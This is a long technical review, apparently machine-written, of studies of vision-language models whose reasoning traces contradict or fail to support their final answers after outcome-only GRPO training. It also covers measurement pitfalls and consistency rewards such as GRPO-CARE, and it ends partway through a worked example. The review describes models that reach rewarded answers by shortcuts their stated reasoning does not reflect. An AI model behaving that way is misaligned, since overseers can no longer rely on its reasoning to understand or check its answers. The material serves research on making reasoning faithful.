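A model's rate of trace-answer inconsistency varies with the benchmark, and some of the variation has little to do with how the model uses its reasoning. Cao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with outcome-only reinforcement learning and tested them on five image benchmarks. The table gives the models' inconsistency rates in percent, with accuracy in brackets. AlgoPuzzleVQA is related to PuzzleVQA, and its puzzles require working through an algorithm.

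| Model | CVBench | MathVista | MathVision | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 (78) | 9.9 (68) | 15.8 (13) | 16.3 (76) | 12.5 (31) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4 (76) | 10.1 (59) | 25.5 (19) | 32.7 (65) | 31.5 (29) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6 (78) | 16.1 (59) | 10.8 (18) | 30.2 (77) | 16.5 (27) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8 (68) | 74.9 (46) | 47.0 (15) | 100 (51) | 96.6 (29) |

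Cao and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency rate depends on how much reasoning a task needs. A model can often read the answer to a perception question directly from the image, while maths problems and puzzles take several steps.

Benchmark difficulty, as measured by accuracy, doesn't explain these inconsistency rates. Qwen2-VL-7B is about equally accurate on CVBench and PuzzleVQA, but its inconsistency rate is three times higher on PuzzleVQA. Its accuracy on MathVision is only 18%, yet its inconsistency rate there is close to its rate on CVBench. The ranking of benchmarks by inconsistency also varies between models. Both Qwen2.5-VL models are more inconsistent on MathVision than on MathVista, while both Qwen2-VL models are more inconsistent on MathVista.

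Each row also covers three separately trained models. Cao and colleagues trained one on spatial questions for CVBench, one on maths problems for MathVista and MathVision, and one on generated puzzles for the last two benchmarks. They trained the maths models for one pass through the data with responses of up to 512 tokens, and the others for two passes with responses of up to 1,024. So the rates of 8.1% on CVBench and 16.3% on PuzzleVQA come from different models as well as different benchmarks.

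All four models were more inconsistent on PuzzleVQA, the kind of puzzle they had trained on, than on AlgoPuzzleVQA, although they were much more accurate on PuzzleVQA. Training on a narrow family of puzzles may have taught them to answer without relying on the reasoning trace, but the benchmarks differ in other ways that could also explain the gap.

Kancheti and colleagues tested a single GRPO-trained model on seven spatial benchmarks, and its inconsistency did rise with difficulty. Its inconsistency rate was 57.1% on MindCube, which asks about a scene shown in several images, and 44.0% on OmniSpatial. The model was also least accurate on these two benchmarks, at about 41% each. The average inconsistency rate over all seven was 26.1%, so the other five must average about 16%.

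Trace quality may be part of the reason. GPT-5.4 judged 37% of the model's statements about the images accurate on MindCube, compared with 73% across the seven benchmarks. When traces are usually wrong, a model rewarded only for correct answers can earn more reward by giving answers that don't follow from them.

### Traces that reach no conclusion

Cao and colleagues count a response as inconsistent if its trace supports a different answer from the one submitted or never commits to an answer. The second case almost certainly accounts for some of Qwen2-VL-2B's 100% inconsistency rate on PuzzleVQA, because if every trace had named an option, even at random, some would have matched the submitted answer by chance. Cao and colleagues note that small models may write incomplete or vacuous traces, and their instructions to the judge say that puzzle traces are often short and may not name any option.

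A small model that writes "let me look at the pattern" and then answers with a letter has skipped the reasoning rather than contradicted itself. A measure that excluded such responses would have almost none left to count for this model, and might report no rate at all. Comparing this model's 100% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 16.3% therefore mixes two kinds of failure, and only separate counts of contradictory traces and traces with no reasoning would show how much each contributes. The same problem probably affects the 2-billion-parameter model's rates on AlgoPuzzleVQA and MathVista.

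### Accuracy and the denominator

In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the correct-but-inconsistent rate, which is the share of all responses that reach a correct answer through a trace that doesn't support it. This rate can't exceed accuracy, so it tends to be low on hard benchmarks even when many of the correct answers lack a supporting trace. The table averages their results over ten open models, excluding the one they trained to improve its reasoning. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct answers that lack a supporting trace. All figures are percentages.

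| Benchmark | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 27.3 | 3.2 | 11.5 |
| MMMU | 53.6 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| We-Math | 63.8 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 37.3 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| MathVista | 70.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

We-Math, a set of school maths problems, has the highest correct-but-inconsistent rate. Jia and colleagues point to its many multiple-choice questions and to models' higher accuracy on it. They also take several models' much lower rates on MathVision as a sign that reasoning and answers match better there, but the last column suggests the opposite. Perception-R1, one of those models, has a lower rate on MathVision (0.95%) than on We-Math (1.43%), but these cases make up a larger share of its correct answers on MathVision (3.5%) than on We-Math (2.2%).

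Counting only correct answers also introduces a bias, because it can make a model look more inconsistent on a harder benchmark even when its answers depart from its trace equally often. Suppose that on each of two benchmarks, a model's answer departs from its trace in 20 of every 100 responses, and 5 of those 20 answers are correct by luck. On the easy benchmark, 60 of the other 80 responses are correct, so 5 of 65 correct answers (8%) are inconsistent. On the hard one, 20 of the other 80 are correct, so 5 of 25 correct answers (20%) are inconsistent.

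Something similar seems to happen in video. Maaz and colleagues tested four earlier video reasoning models on five general benchmarks and six that demand more reasoning. They used the same frame sampling for every model but kept each model's own prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that match the trace.

| Model | General, correct answers | Reasoning, correct answers | General, all answers | Reasoning, all answers |
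|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 79.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| VideoRFT | 84.1 | 75.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

Every model is less consistent on the reasoning benchmarks than on the general ones when only correct answers are counted, but slightly more consistent when all answers are counted. The models get about 65% of the general questions right and 39% of the reasoning questions, so a larger share of their correct answers on the reasoning benchmarks is probably lucky.

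Accuracy leaves much of the difference in inconsistency rates between benchmarks unexplained. VideoChat-R1.5 answers 66% of MVBench questions and 67% of MMVU questions correctly, but its reasoning traces support 69% of its correct answers on MVBench and 93% on MMVU.

### Answer format and agreement by chance

Multiple-choice questions can create mismatches that open-ended questions wouldn't. In one response that Jia and colleagues publish, the model solves 2z − 15 = 7 and gets z = 11, which is right for that equation. After finding that 11 isn't among the options, it changes its answer to 12 and selects the matching letter. Without options, it would presumably have answered 11. Options also make a correct answer more likely after a failed derivation, since a guess among four letters is right a quarter of the time and a guess at a number almost never is.

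Fewer options also mean more agreement by luck. Suppose a model answers two linked yes/no questions, gets each right with probability $p$, and makes its errors independently. It will get both right or both wrong with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 50%, and at $p = 0.9$ it is 82%. The more accurate model looks far more consistent, as GPT-5 did on SEAM, simply because it is right more often.

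On ConVBench, Jing and colleagues report a consistency of 76.8% for GPT-4.1 and 53.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models' accuracies on single questions are about 83% and 56%, so the formula gives chance agreement of 71% and 51%. GPT-4.1 is therefore about five points above chance and Qwen2.5-VL-7B two or three, and most of the 23-point gap in consistency comes from the difference in accuracy. The calculation is rough because it assumes that direct and indirect questions are equally hard and have two options each. If one kind of question is harder, chance agreement is lower.

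Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. On the rough figures above, it is about 0.19 for GPT-4.1 and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

How often a trace's conclusion and the submitted answer would disagree by chance depends on the benchmark. On a two-option test where each is right 90% of the time, they would disagree in 18% of responses if they were independent. On an open-ended maths test where each is right 20% of the time and two wrong answers almost never match, they would disagree in about 96%. An inconsistency rate of 18% would therefore indicate no link between trace and answer on the first test, but a strong link on the second.

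On CVBench, at least, chance can't account for most of the agreement between traces and answers. If every question had two options and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's traces were as accurate as its answers, traces unrelated to the answers would conflict with them about 34% of the time, but Cao and colleagues found a conflict rate of 8.1%.

### Averaging over benchmarks

Many papers report one average across benchmarks, which depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. Kancheti and colleagues weight their seven benchmarks equally when averaging accuracy, and presumably do the same for inconsistency. OmniSpatial has about 1,500 questions and SAT-Real has 150, so each SAT-Real question affects the average about ten times as much as an OmniSpatial question. The paper's abstract gives the GRPO model's inconsistency rate as 24.5%, but its results give 26.1%.

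Pooling all the questions would instead let the large benchmarks dominate. Suppose a model had an inconsistency rate of 44% on OmniSpatial and 10% on SAT-Real. The equal-weight average would be 27%, but the pooled rate would be 41% (675 of 1,650 responses). Both choices are valid, since the equal-weight figure describes a typical benchmark in the collection and the pooled figure describes a typical question.

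Drawing the same number of questions from every benchmark, say 500, makes the two averages equal and gives every benchmark a similar margin of error. For a true rate of 15%, sampling error is about three points either way with 500 questions and nearly six with 150. The average still depends on which benchmarks are included. Without MindCube and OmniSpatial, the average for Kancheti and colleagues' GRPO model would fall from 26% to about 16%.

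### How reliable the judges are

Papers also use different judge models. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5, Kancheti and colleagues used GPT-5.4, and Maaz and colleagues used Alibaba's open Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Kancheti and colleagues used a different judge in training, so their final model couldn't benefit from habits learned to suit the evaluator. Maaz and colleagues used the same judge to train and evaluate Video-R2. This doesn't affect their scores for the four older video models, but it makes comparisons between those models and Video-R2 less certain.

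The most useful human check comes from *AutoRubric*, for which Jia and colleagues read the responses behind 100 of their judge's verdicts, chosen at random, 20 from each of five benchmarks. The judge had found over 85% of the inconsistent responses (recall), and over 90% of the responses it flagged were inconsistent (precision). But a random sample of 100 responses may contain only 10 to 20 inconsistent ones, in which case a single verdict changes the recall by 5 to 10 percentage points. Twenty responses per benchmark are also too few to show whether the judge is worse on some benchmarks than on others.

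Errors of this size matter much more when inconsistency is rare than when it is common. If the true rate is 15%, a judge with 85% recall and 90% precision reports 14.2%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. The same judge wrongly flags about 1.7% of consistent responses, so it would report a rate of 1.7% for a model that never contradicted itself and 2.5% for one with a true rate of 1%. A better judge would raise fewer false alarms, but comparing two very low rates still requires checking how often it raises them.

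Kancheti and colleagues' appendix on judge validation reports a kappa of 0.997, almost perfect agreement, between GPT-5 and a small model that marks final answers as right or wrong. This comparison doesn't test the GPT-5.4 judge of consistency, and it uses no human labels. Marking an answer against a key is also much easier than finding the conclusion of a rambling trace.

Maaz and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that their judge rarely misses contradictions in clean text. After it had removed inconsistent examples from the training data, they read 500 of the remaining examples and found no inconsistencies. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the correct answer when it wrote these traces, so there were probably few contradictions to miss. The responses of a 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning are likely to be messier.

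Consistency may also be harder to judge on some tasks than on others. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to reproduce GPT-5's verdicts, and it matched them on 97% of puzzle responses, 89% of spatial ones and 81% of maths ones. These figures don't show how often GPT-5's verdicts were correct. But if consistency is harder to learn to judge in maths, GPT-5 may also judge it less reliably there, and part of the difference in inconsistency rates between benchmarks could come from the judge.

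### Plausible explanations and lenient judges

More generally, well-written reasoning may make judges lenient. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 multimodal models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the proposed answer the same and added or removed an explanation for it.

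On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when given no explanation, 28.6% when given a step-by-step rationale, and 29.7% when given a plain justification. Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques lowered the rejection rate no more than the plain justification did. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1% with either the rationale or the plain justification, a difference of only eight of the 96 wrong answers in the test.

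The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when explanations were attached. The explanations mainly made them more likely to accept an answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, which made the problem hard to see. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

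These results don't carry over directly to judges of trace-answer consistency, which compare two pieces of text and don't need to check either against the image. One control condition is mildly reassuring. When Cai and colleagues attached a rationale from a different question, all 14 judges became more likely to reject the answer, so a mismatched explanation does affect their verdicts. But a rationale about another image is much easier to spot than a trace that discusses the right objects and then switches to a different conclusion in the last line.

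A judge is probably more likely to be lenient when it gives one verdict on the whole response, as in Kancheti and colleagues' set-up, than when it must first write down the trace's conclusion. Leniency is a more direct concern for their other measure, in which GPT-5.4 reads the earlier reasoning and then decides whether the next statement about the image is accurate.

### Consistent and wrong

A model could have an inconsistency rate of zero, measured without error, and still give wrong answers. Cao and colleagues found that about three quarters of the GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's consistent responses on MathVision were wrong, compared with a quarter on PuzzleVQA.

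When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its consistency gives some indication of whether it is correct, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' test with reworded questions. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, found the same for charts. They drew the same data in several styles and measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its answer. This agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, but 97 of the 900 answers were consistent and wrong.

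Khanbayov and Kurban explain that restyling a chart can't expose a mistake the model makes in every style. If a model reads every bar as 10 units too high, it reads a bar of 40 as 50 in each version of the chart, and its answers agree. They therefore change the data in a way that should change the answer by a known amount. If they double the data, the bar becomes 80 and the model reads it as 90, but twice its original answer is 100, so the mismatch reveals the mistake. The test doesn't require an answer key because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

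Each such edit misses some errors. A model that reads every bar as twice its height passes the doubling test, because it reads 40 as 80 and, after the data is doubled, reads 80 as 160. Adding 5 to the data exposes the error, because the reading rises by 10. More generally, if the model reads a true value $a$ as $\alpha a + \beta$, multiplying the data by $c$ produces a discrepancy of $\beta(1-c)$, and adding $\delta$ produces one of $\delta(\alpha-1)$. Both are zero only if $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, meaning the model reads the chart correctly, so the two edits together detect every error of this form.

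It is harder to catch a model that mixes up labels. If a model always confuses bars A and B, swapping their labels changes its answer exactly as the test requires.

Multiplying the chart's data exposed 57 of the 64 stable wrong answers to which that edit applied, adding a constant exposed 48 of 64, and swapping two labels exposed 2 of 31. Together, the edits flagged 54% of all 97 stable wrong answers, at a threshold that also flagged 14% of correct answers. The method needs the data behind the chart, so it can't be applied to an ordinary photograph. The problem it addresses is not limited to charts, though, because any benchmark that only checks whether answers stay the same will pass a model that gives the same wrong answer each time.

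### Agreement without influence

A trace can also match an answer without having led to it. A model might recognise the answer from the image at once and then write a derivation that ends in it. If it did this every time, its inconsistency rate would be zero, but its traces would not show how it chose its answers.

Researchers often call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how a model reached its answer. *Faithful GRPO* and *AutoRubric* use the word more loosely. *Faithful GRPO* tests whether a trace leads to the submitted answer and describes the image accurately, and *AutoRubric* treats agreement between trace and answer as a measure of faithfulness. A trace could pass all of these tests even if the model chose its answer first and wrote the derivation to fit.

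Testing whether a trace influences the answer requires changing the trace. Lyu and colleagues inserted false sentences, which affected the answers, but the models often still answered correctly. An inserted sentence is also unlike anything the model would have written, so the result may not show how much the model relies on its own reasoning.

An inconsistent response is more informative than a consistent one about whether the model took its answer from the trace. If a trace ends with X = −11 and the model submits 10, the model can't simply have copied its conclusion. If both are 10, the model may have followed the trace, or it might have answered 10 anyway.

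## How rewarding only correct answers changes inconsistency

Outcome-only reinforcement learning gives full reward for a correct final answer, even when the answer contradicts the response's own reasoning. In most studies, trace-answer inconsistency rises with this training, in some cases to more than three times its starting rate. But the reward does not directly favour inconsistency, and in a few experiments inconsistency fell.

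### A group of four rollouts

Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts for one question, all in the required format.

| Rollout | Final answer | Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | agrees with the answer | 1 | +1 |
| B | correct | supports another answer | 1 | +1 |
| C | wrong | agrees with the answer | 0 | −1 |
| D | wrong | supports another answer | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training therefore reinforces B as much as A, including the part of B's trace that leads to a different answer. It also discourages C, whose wrong answer matches its reasoning, as much as D.

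In this group the effects on consistency cancel out, because one consistent and one inconsistent rollout gain while one of each loses. More generally, let $a$ be the share of rollouts that are correct, $p_c$ the share of correct rollouts that are inconsistent, and $p_w$ the share of wrong rollouts that are inconsistent. Adding up the advantages of the inconsistent rollouts and dividing by the size of the group gives

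$$\sqrt{a(1-a)}\,(p_c - p_w).$$

Training pushes the model towards inconsistency on a question only if this is positive, meaning that inconsistent rollouts are more common among the right answers than among the wrong ones. That can happen if the model often recognises the answer from the image but reasons about it badly, because it then gets more reward by departing from the trace than by following it. If the traces are more reliable than a direct guess, the same reward should make the model more consistent. The formula covers only a single question, though, and training on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others.

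### Inconsistency over the course of training

Kancheti and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on written traces, then trained it for 1,000 steps with rewards for accuracy and format. During the second stage, its average accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of all responses whose trace contradicted the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. Two spatial reasoning models from other groups, TreeVGR and ViGoRL-Spatial, had contradiction rates of 26.0% and 16.2% on the same benchmarks.

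The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when prompted to reason first, so after a thousand steps of training, the model that reasons was only slightly more accurate than the original answering directly. The model could have improved by learning to answer from the image regardless of what its reasoning trace contains, which would also increase inconsistency.

Jia and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL, a collection of questions with images. On 2,500 test questions from five benchmarks, the inconsistency rate rose from about 5% before training to 6% at step 60 and 19% by step 140. The correct-but-inconsistent rate rose from 2% to 6%.

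Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but nearly all of that gain came from correct answers that their reasoning traces didn't support. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their traces was 47.3% before training and 47.4% at the end. This share peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, so stopping then would have avoided most of the increase in inconsistency while lowering final accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

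The table splits these results by type of question. All figures are percentages of the questions of that type.

| | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, before | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.8 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 44.7 |
| Inconsistency rate | 5.9 | 20.4 | 1.8 | 14.7 |
| Correct but inconsistent | 2.4 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Multiple-choice questions had the higher rate both times, but the open-ended rate grew about eightfold, so answer options can't be the whole cause. Jia and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions, the model typically settles on one option in its trace but submits the letter of another, while on open-ended questions it derives one result and then submits a different number with no new derivation.

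After training, the submitted answer was wrong in about two thirds of inconsistent multiple-choice responses and four fifths of inconsistent open-ended ones. A reward for correct answers doesn't reinforce these wrong answers. The model may have learned a general tendency to submit answers that differ from its reasoning trace, even where this didn't help.

Cao and colleagues collected the largest set of judged responses. They saved each of their Qwen models early, midway and late in training, and had GPT-5 judge about 719,000 responses to the training questions. Inconsistency was present throughout and often grew. But the set has no responses from before training, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency training added.

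Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, also found that accuracy rose during training while agreement between trace and answer fell. Adding correct and misleading captions to the training examples made the model harder to mislead, but agreement still fell.

### Training that lowered inconsistency

The choice of training questions can reverse the trend. Jia and colleagues also ran GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems without images, and tested the trained model on the same five multimodal benchmarks. The inconsistency rate fell from 5.04% to 3.44%, and accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%.

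During GSM8K training, the judge flagged at most 0.4% of the 500 rollouts it inspected at each checkpoint as inconsistent, compared with 6.2% to 10.8% for ViRL. GRPO can only reinforce an inconsistent response if the model produces one, and on GSM8K it almost never did. In arithmetic problems with numerical answers, an answer that departs from the working is also unlikely to be correct. But the two datasets differ in more than whether they have images, and Jia and colleagues don't present the comparison as a clean test of the effect of images.

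The ViRL run in this comparison ended with an inconsistency rate of 8.24%, less than half of the 19% in the main experiment. Both runs used outcome-only rewards and the same data source, so how much inconsistency rises can vary a lot even within one study.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports another exception, in models that reason about a road scene and then produce a path for the car. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, training for an accurate path cut the average error by about a third and raised overall consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%. Scores on the two checks of whether the reasoning supported the action rose from 60.1% to 73.6% and from 43.2% to 59.1%.

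A path is much harder to guess than one of four letters, so the reasoning may be more useful for earning reward. The starting point was also very low, and most responses still failed the overall test after training.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with GRPO

Huang and colleagues compared a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning with the same model after further GRPO training on 9,200 image and video questions. The share of responses whose reasoning trace matched the answer fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU. Human experts also found a decline, from 88% to 82% on MathVista and from 86% to 82% on MMVU, but they read only 50 responses per benchmark, so these drops amount to three and two responses.

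The same GRPO training raised option-shuffling consistency on MMVU from 31.4% to 49.8%. If GRPO made the model less likely to copy the option letter at the end of its trace, its answers would contradict the trace more often but be more consistent when the options are shuffled. This would explain both results, so the higher shuffling score is not good evidence that GRPO tied answers more closely to reasoning.

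In a golf video example from Chen and colleagues, the more consistent model gave the wrong answer. The models had to choose what the player should do next, with the ball already on the tee. In its trace, the supervised fine-tuned model described the ball being hit, which hadn't happened, and concluded that the player should walk towards the golf balls. It submitted that as its answer. The GRPO model concluded in its trace that the player should move the ball to the tee, but it submitted the correct answer, "hit ball with club". Across the hardest part of the test set, GRPO scored 46.7% and supervised fine-tuning 42.7%.

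Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the main comparison for models outside the Qwen family. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, they trained versions of Qwen, Phi, Gemma and LLaVA to judge whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's rationales made the models' own rationales agree better with their decisions.

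GRPO with a reward for the answer did badly on the task, with balanced accuracy between 55.3% and 69.2% for the four models, compared with 72.5% to 75.7% after fine-tuning on rationales. The GRPO models classified far too many images as persuasive, a bias they had before training. Training may have strengthened this bias, since a "persuasive" verdict earns a reward whenever it is right. A model that gives most images the same verdict could also contradict the reasoning it has just generated.

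The better agreement between rationale and decision seems to depend on training with written rationales. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on labels alone, which, like rewarding only correct answers, leaves the reasoning unsupervised. When they then asked these models for a rationale first, LLaVA failed to write one in 86.4% of cases, and Gemma's rationales matched its decisions only 81.2% of the time.

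### Whether the trace or the answer is usually right

Outcome-only training could encourage models to depart from their reasoning traces if doing so usually gives a better answer. Studies disagree on whether it does. In the inconsistent cases Cao and colleagues examined, the final answer was right more often than the trace. Huang and colleagues found the reverse for Video-R1 on MMVU, where only the trace was right in 18.4% of responses and only the answer was right in 2.5%, although the 18.4% may be much too high.

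Cao and colleagues' results on PuzzleVQA fit the view that departing from the reasoning trace helps a model answer correctly. After training that rewarded only correct answers, 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses gave a right answer that didn't match the reasoning, and 3.6% gave a wrong answer that didn't match it, so the answer was right in 78% of the inconsistent responses. Inconsistency was also slightly more common among right answers (17%) than among wrong ones (15%). The model had trained on puzzles of the same kind, so it may have learned to recognise answers that it couldn't derive in words.

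Huang and colleagues argue that GRPO does harm in both kinds of mismatch. A wrong answer after sound reasoning gets a negative advantage, which suppresses the sound reasoning. A right answer after faulty reasoning gets a positive advantage, which reinforces whatever shortcut produced it. This argument is correct but incomplete. If their figures of 18.4% and 2.5% are typical, GRPO should also bring answers back towards the traces, because a rollout with sound reasoning scores worse when the submitted answer differs from the one the reasoning reached. However, their own comparison found that GRPO made answers and traces disagree more often.

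Overall percentages can't show how rewarding only correct answers changes inconsistency, because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same question. Suppose 80 of 100 responses to an easy question are correct, 20 of 100 responses to a hard question are correct, and the inconsistent responses are as follows:

| | Inconsistent among right answers | Inconsistent among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
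| Easy question | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Hard question | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both together | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

On each of the two questions, inconsistent traces are more likely to reach the right answer, so rewarding only correct answers would encourage inconsistency. The combined figures suggest the opposite because the hard question produces most of the wrong answers and most of the inconsistent traces. Jia and colleagues found that wrong answers were inconsistent more often than right ones, but their results could hide a similar pattern. Checking this would require separate rates for each question.

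Departing from a reasoning trace can help when the trace is bad. Zhao and colleagues began the traces of five trained models with misleading reasoning, and several of the models remained highly accurate. Many of their correct answers contradicted the traces. The models that best resisted the misleading text were also the most inconsistent, even when no such text was inserted.

### Shortcuts or the KL penalty

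The usual explanation for the rise in inconsistency is that the model finds shortcuts to the right answer that bypass its reasoning trace. Cao and colleagues and Kancheti and colleagues both favour this explanation, and *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) reports that outcome rewards encourage models to reach right answers through wrong reasoning in multiple-choice tasks.

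Zhao and colleagues tested how much five models rely on their traces by replacing each trace with a fixed, uninformative sentence. Other groups had trained the models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Across five spatial benchmarks, accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 points. On one set of multi-step questions, it rose by 6.2 points for SpaceR and 5.2 points for ViGoRL-Spatial. The models did become less certain of their answers. These results show that the models could answer without relying on the trace, but not that reinforcement learning gave them this ability, since the original model could also answer well directly.

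Chen and colleagues put part of the blame on the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy. For a trace $t$ and an answer $a$, the divergence from the reference splits into two parts:

$$D(\pi_\theta(t,a)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(t,a)) = D(\pi_\theta(t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)) + \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[D(\pi_\theta(a \mid t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid t))\big].$$

The first part of the penalty limits changes to the wording of the trace, and the second limits changes to how the answer depends on the trace. If a response has 195 tokens of reasoning and 5 of answer, a penalty averaged over tokens gives the answer only 2.5% of the weight. The model can then change its answers fairly freely, but not the reasoning that should lead to them.

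They tested this on SEED-Bench-R1, their benchmark of first-person videos in which the model chooses the next action. All the versions in the table reward only the answer and format. Consistency is the percentage of responses whose trace GPT-4.1 judged to support the answer. Accuracy is measured on the hardest of the benchmark's three levels.

| KL penalty | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
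| Standard | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| Slowly updated reference | 60.0 | 49.4 |
| Slowly updated reference, high-accuracy rollouts only | 61.7 | 49.2 |
| As above, with separate penalties for trace and answer | 76.8 | 47.5 |
| None | 70.0 | 51.3 |

Removing the penalty raised consistency by 12 points while the reward stayed the same, so the penalty seems to make responses less consistent. But 30% of responses were still inconsistent without it, so those must have another cause.

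Separate penalties gave higher consistency than no penalty, which suggests that the problem is how the penalty is spread over the response. Giving the answer its own penalty may help preserve the link between trace and answer that the reference model already had. The fair comparison for separate penalties is the 61.7% in the row above, which also uses the updated reference and the restriction to high-accuracy rollouts. Accuracy with separate penalties was almost four points lower than with no penalty.

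GPT-4.1's verdicts had a correlation of 0.82 with human judgements on 100 responses, so errors in its judging are unlikely to explain differences of 12 or 15 points. A greater limitation is that the ablation compares ways of running GRPO but gives no consistency rate for the model before GRPO, so it can't show how much consistency the model lost.

Other studies suggest that the KL penalty matters less. Kancheti and colleagues gave it a smaller weight (reported as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*), but inconsistency still more than tripled. When they kept a KL penalty and added requirements for consistency and accurate description of the image, the inconsistency rate fell to 1.7%. The penalty may make inconsistency worse, but leaving these requirements out of the reward looks like the more important cause.

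### Model size

Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues gave the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL the same outcome-only training. The larger model started with a lower correct-but-inconsistent rate, but the rate rose for both. Cao and colleagues found by far the most inconsistency in their 2-billion-parameter model, partly because its traces often reached no conclusion. They didn't test models above 7 billion parameters because of the compute required. Results from two or three sizes within this range are weak evidence about models many times larger.

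Closed commercial models give some indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that misleading text also lowered these models' accuracy, but their traces were generally more consistent with their answers than those of the open 7-billion-parameter models. The closed models often pointed out the misleading text and sometimes corrected themselves. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from how open models are currently trained with reinforcement learning, not from the task itself. Size could be just as important, since the closed models differ from the open ones in both size and training, and the comparison covers only finished models.

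*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for large reasoning models, also reports that this kind of training can make reasoning less faithful while answers stay accurate. However, contradictions between reasoning and answer were comparatively rare in ordinary responses. Most of the failures appeared after the researchers inserted reasoning that supported a different conclusion.

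## Consistency rewards computed from the model's own answers

A consistency reward can favour correct answers that the trace supports over correct answers that it contradicts. Several methods compute this reward without an outside judge. Most of them run the model, or a copy of it, again on part or all of its own trace and check how stable the answer is. These methods still need the answer key, because they add the consistency reward to the usual accuracy reward.

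### GRPO-CARE's likelihood bonus

GRPO-CARE, the method that Chen and colleagues developed for video questions, removes the KL penalty and adds a bonus for correct answers that seem to follow from their traces. For each question, it works like this:

1. The model samples eight rollouts, and a program scores each one for accuracy and format.
2. The method keeps the rollouts whose accuracy reward is at least the group average, and at least 0.1. If the rewards are 1 and 0, it keeps exactly the correct ones.
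3. A second copy of the model, the reference, reads the question, the video and the trace. It then gives a probability for each token of the submitted answer.
4. The method averages these probabilities and caps the result at 0.95.
5. It averages the capped values over the kept rollouts and subtracts a margin of 0.01. Each kept rollout at or above this baseline gets a bonus of 0.5.
6. GRPO computes the advantages from the total rewards as usual.

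For an answer $a$ with trace $t$, the value in steps 3 and 4 is

$$\tilde p = \min\left(0.95,\ \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i} \pi_\phi(a_i \mid x, q, t, a_{<i})\right),$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reference, $x$ the video and $q$ the question. The reference starts out identical to the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$. Every ten steps it moves slightly towards that model:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.995\,\phi + 0.005\,\theta.$$

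It changes slowly. After 1,000 steps, the original weights still make up about 61% of it.

In the earlier group of four rollouts, A and B were both correct, but only A's trace supported its answer. Suppose the reference gives A's answer a probability of 0.9 and B's a probability of 0.3. The baseline is then 0.59, and only A gets the bonus.

| Rollout | Final answer | Trace | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
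|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | agrees with the answer | 1.5 | +1.35 | +1 |
| B | correct | supports another answer | 1 | +0.58 | +1 |
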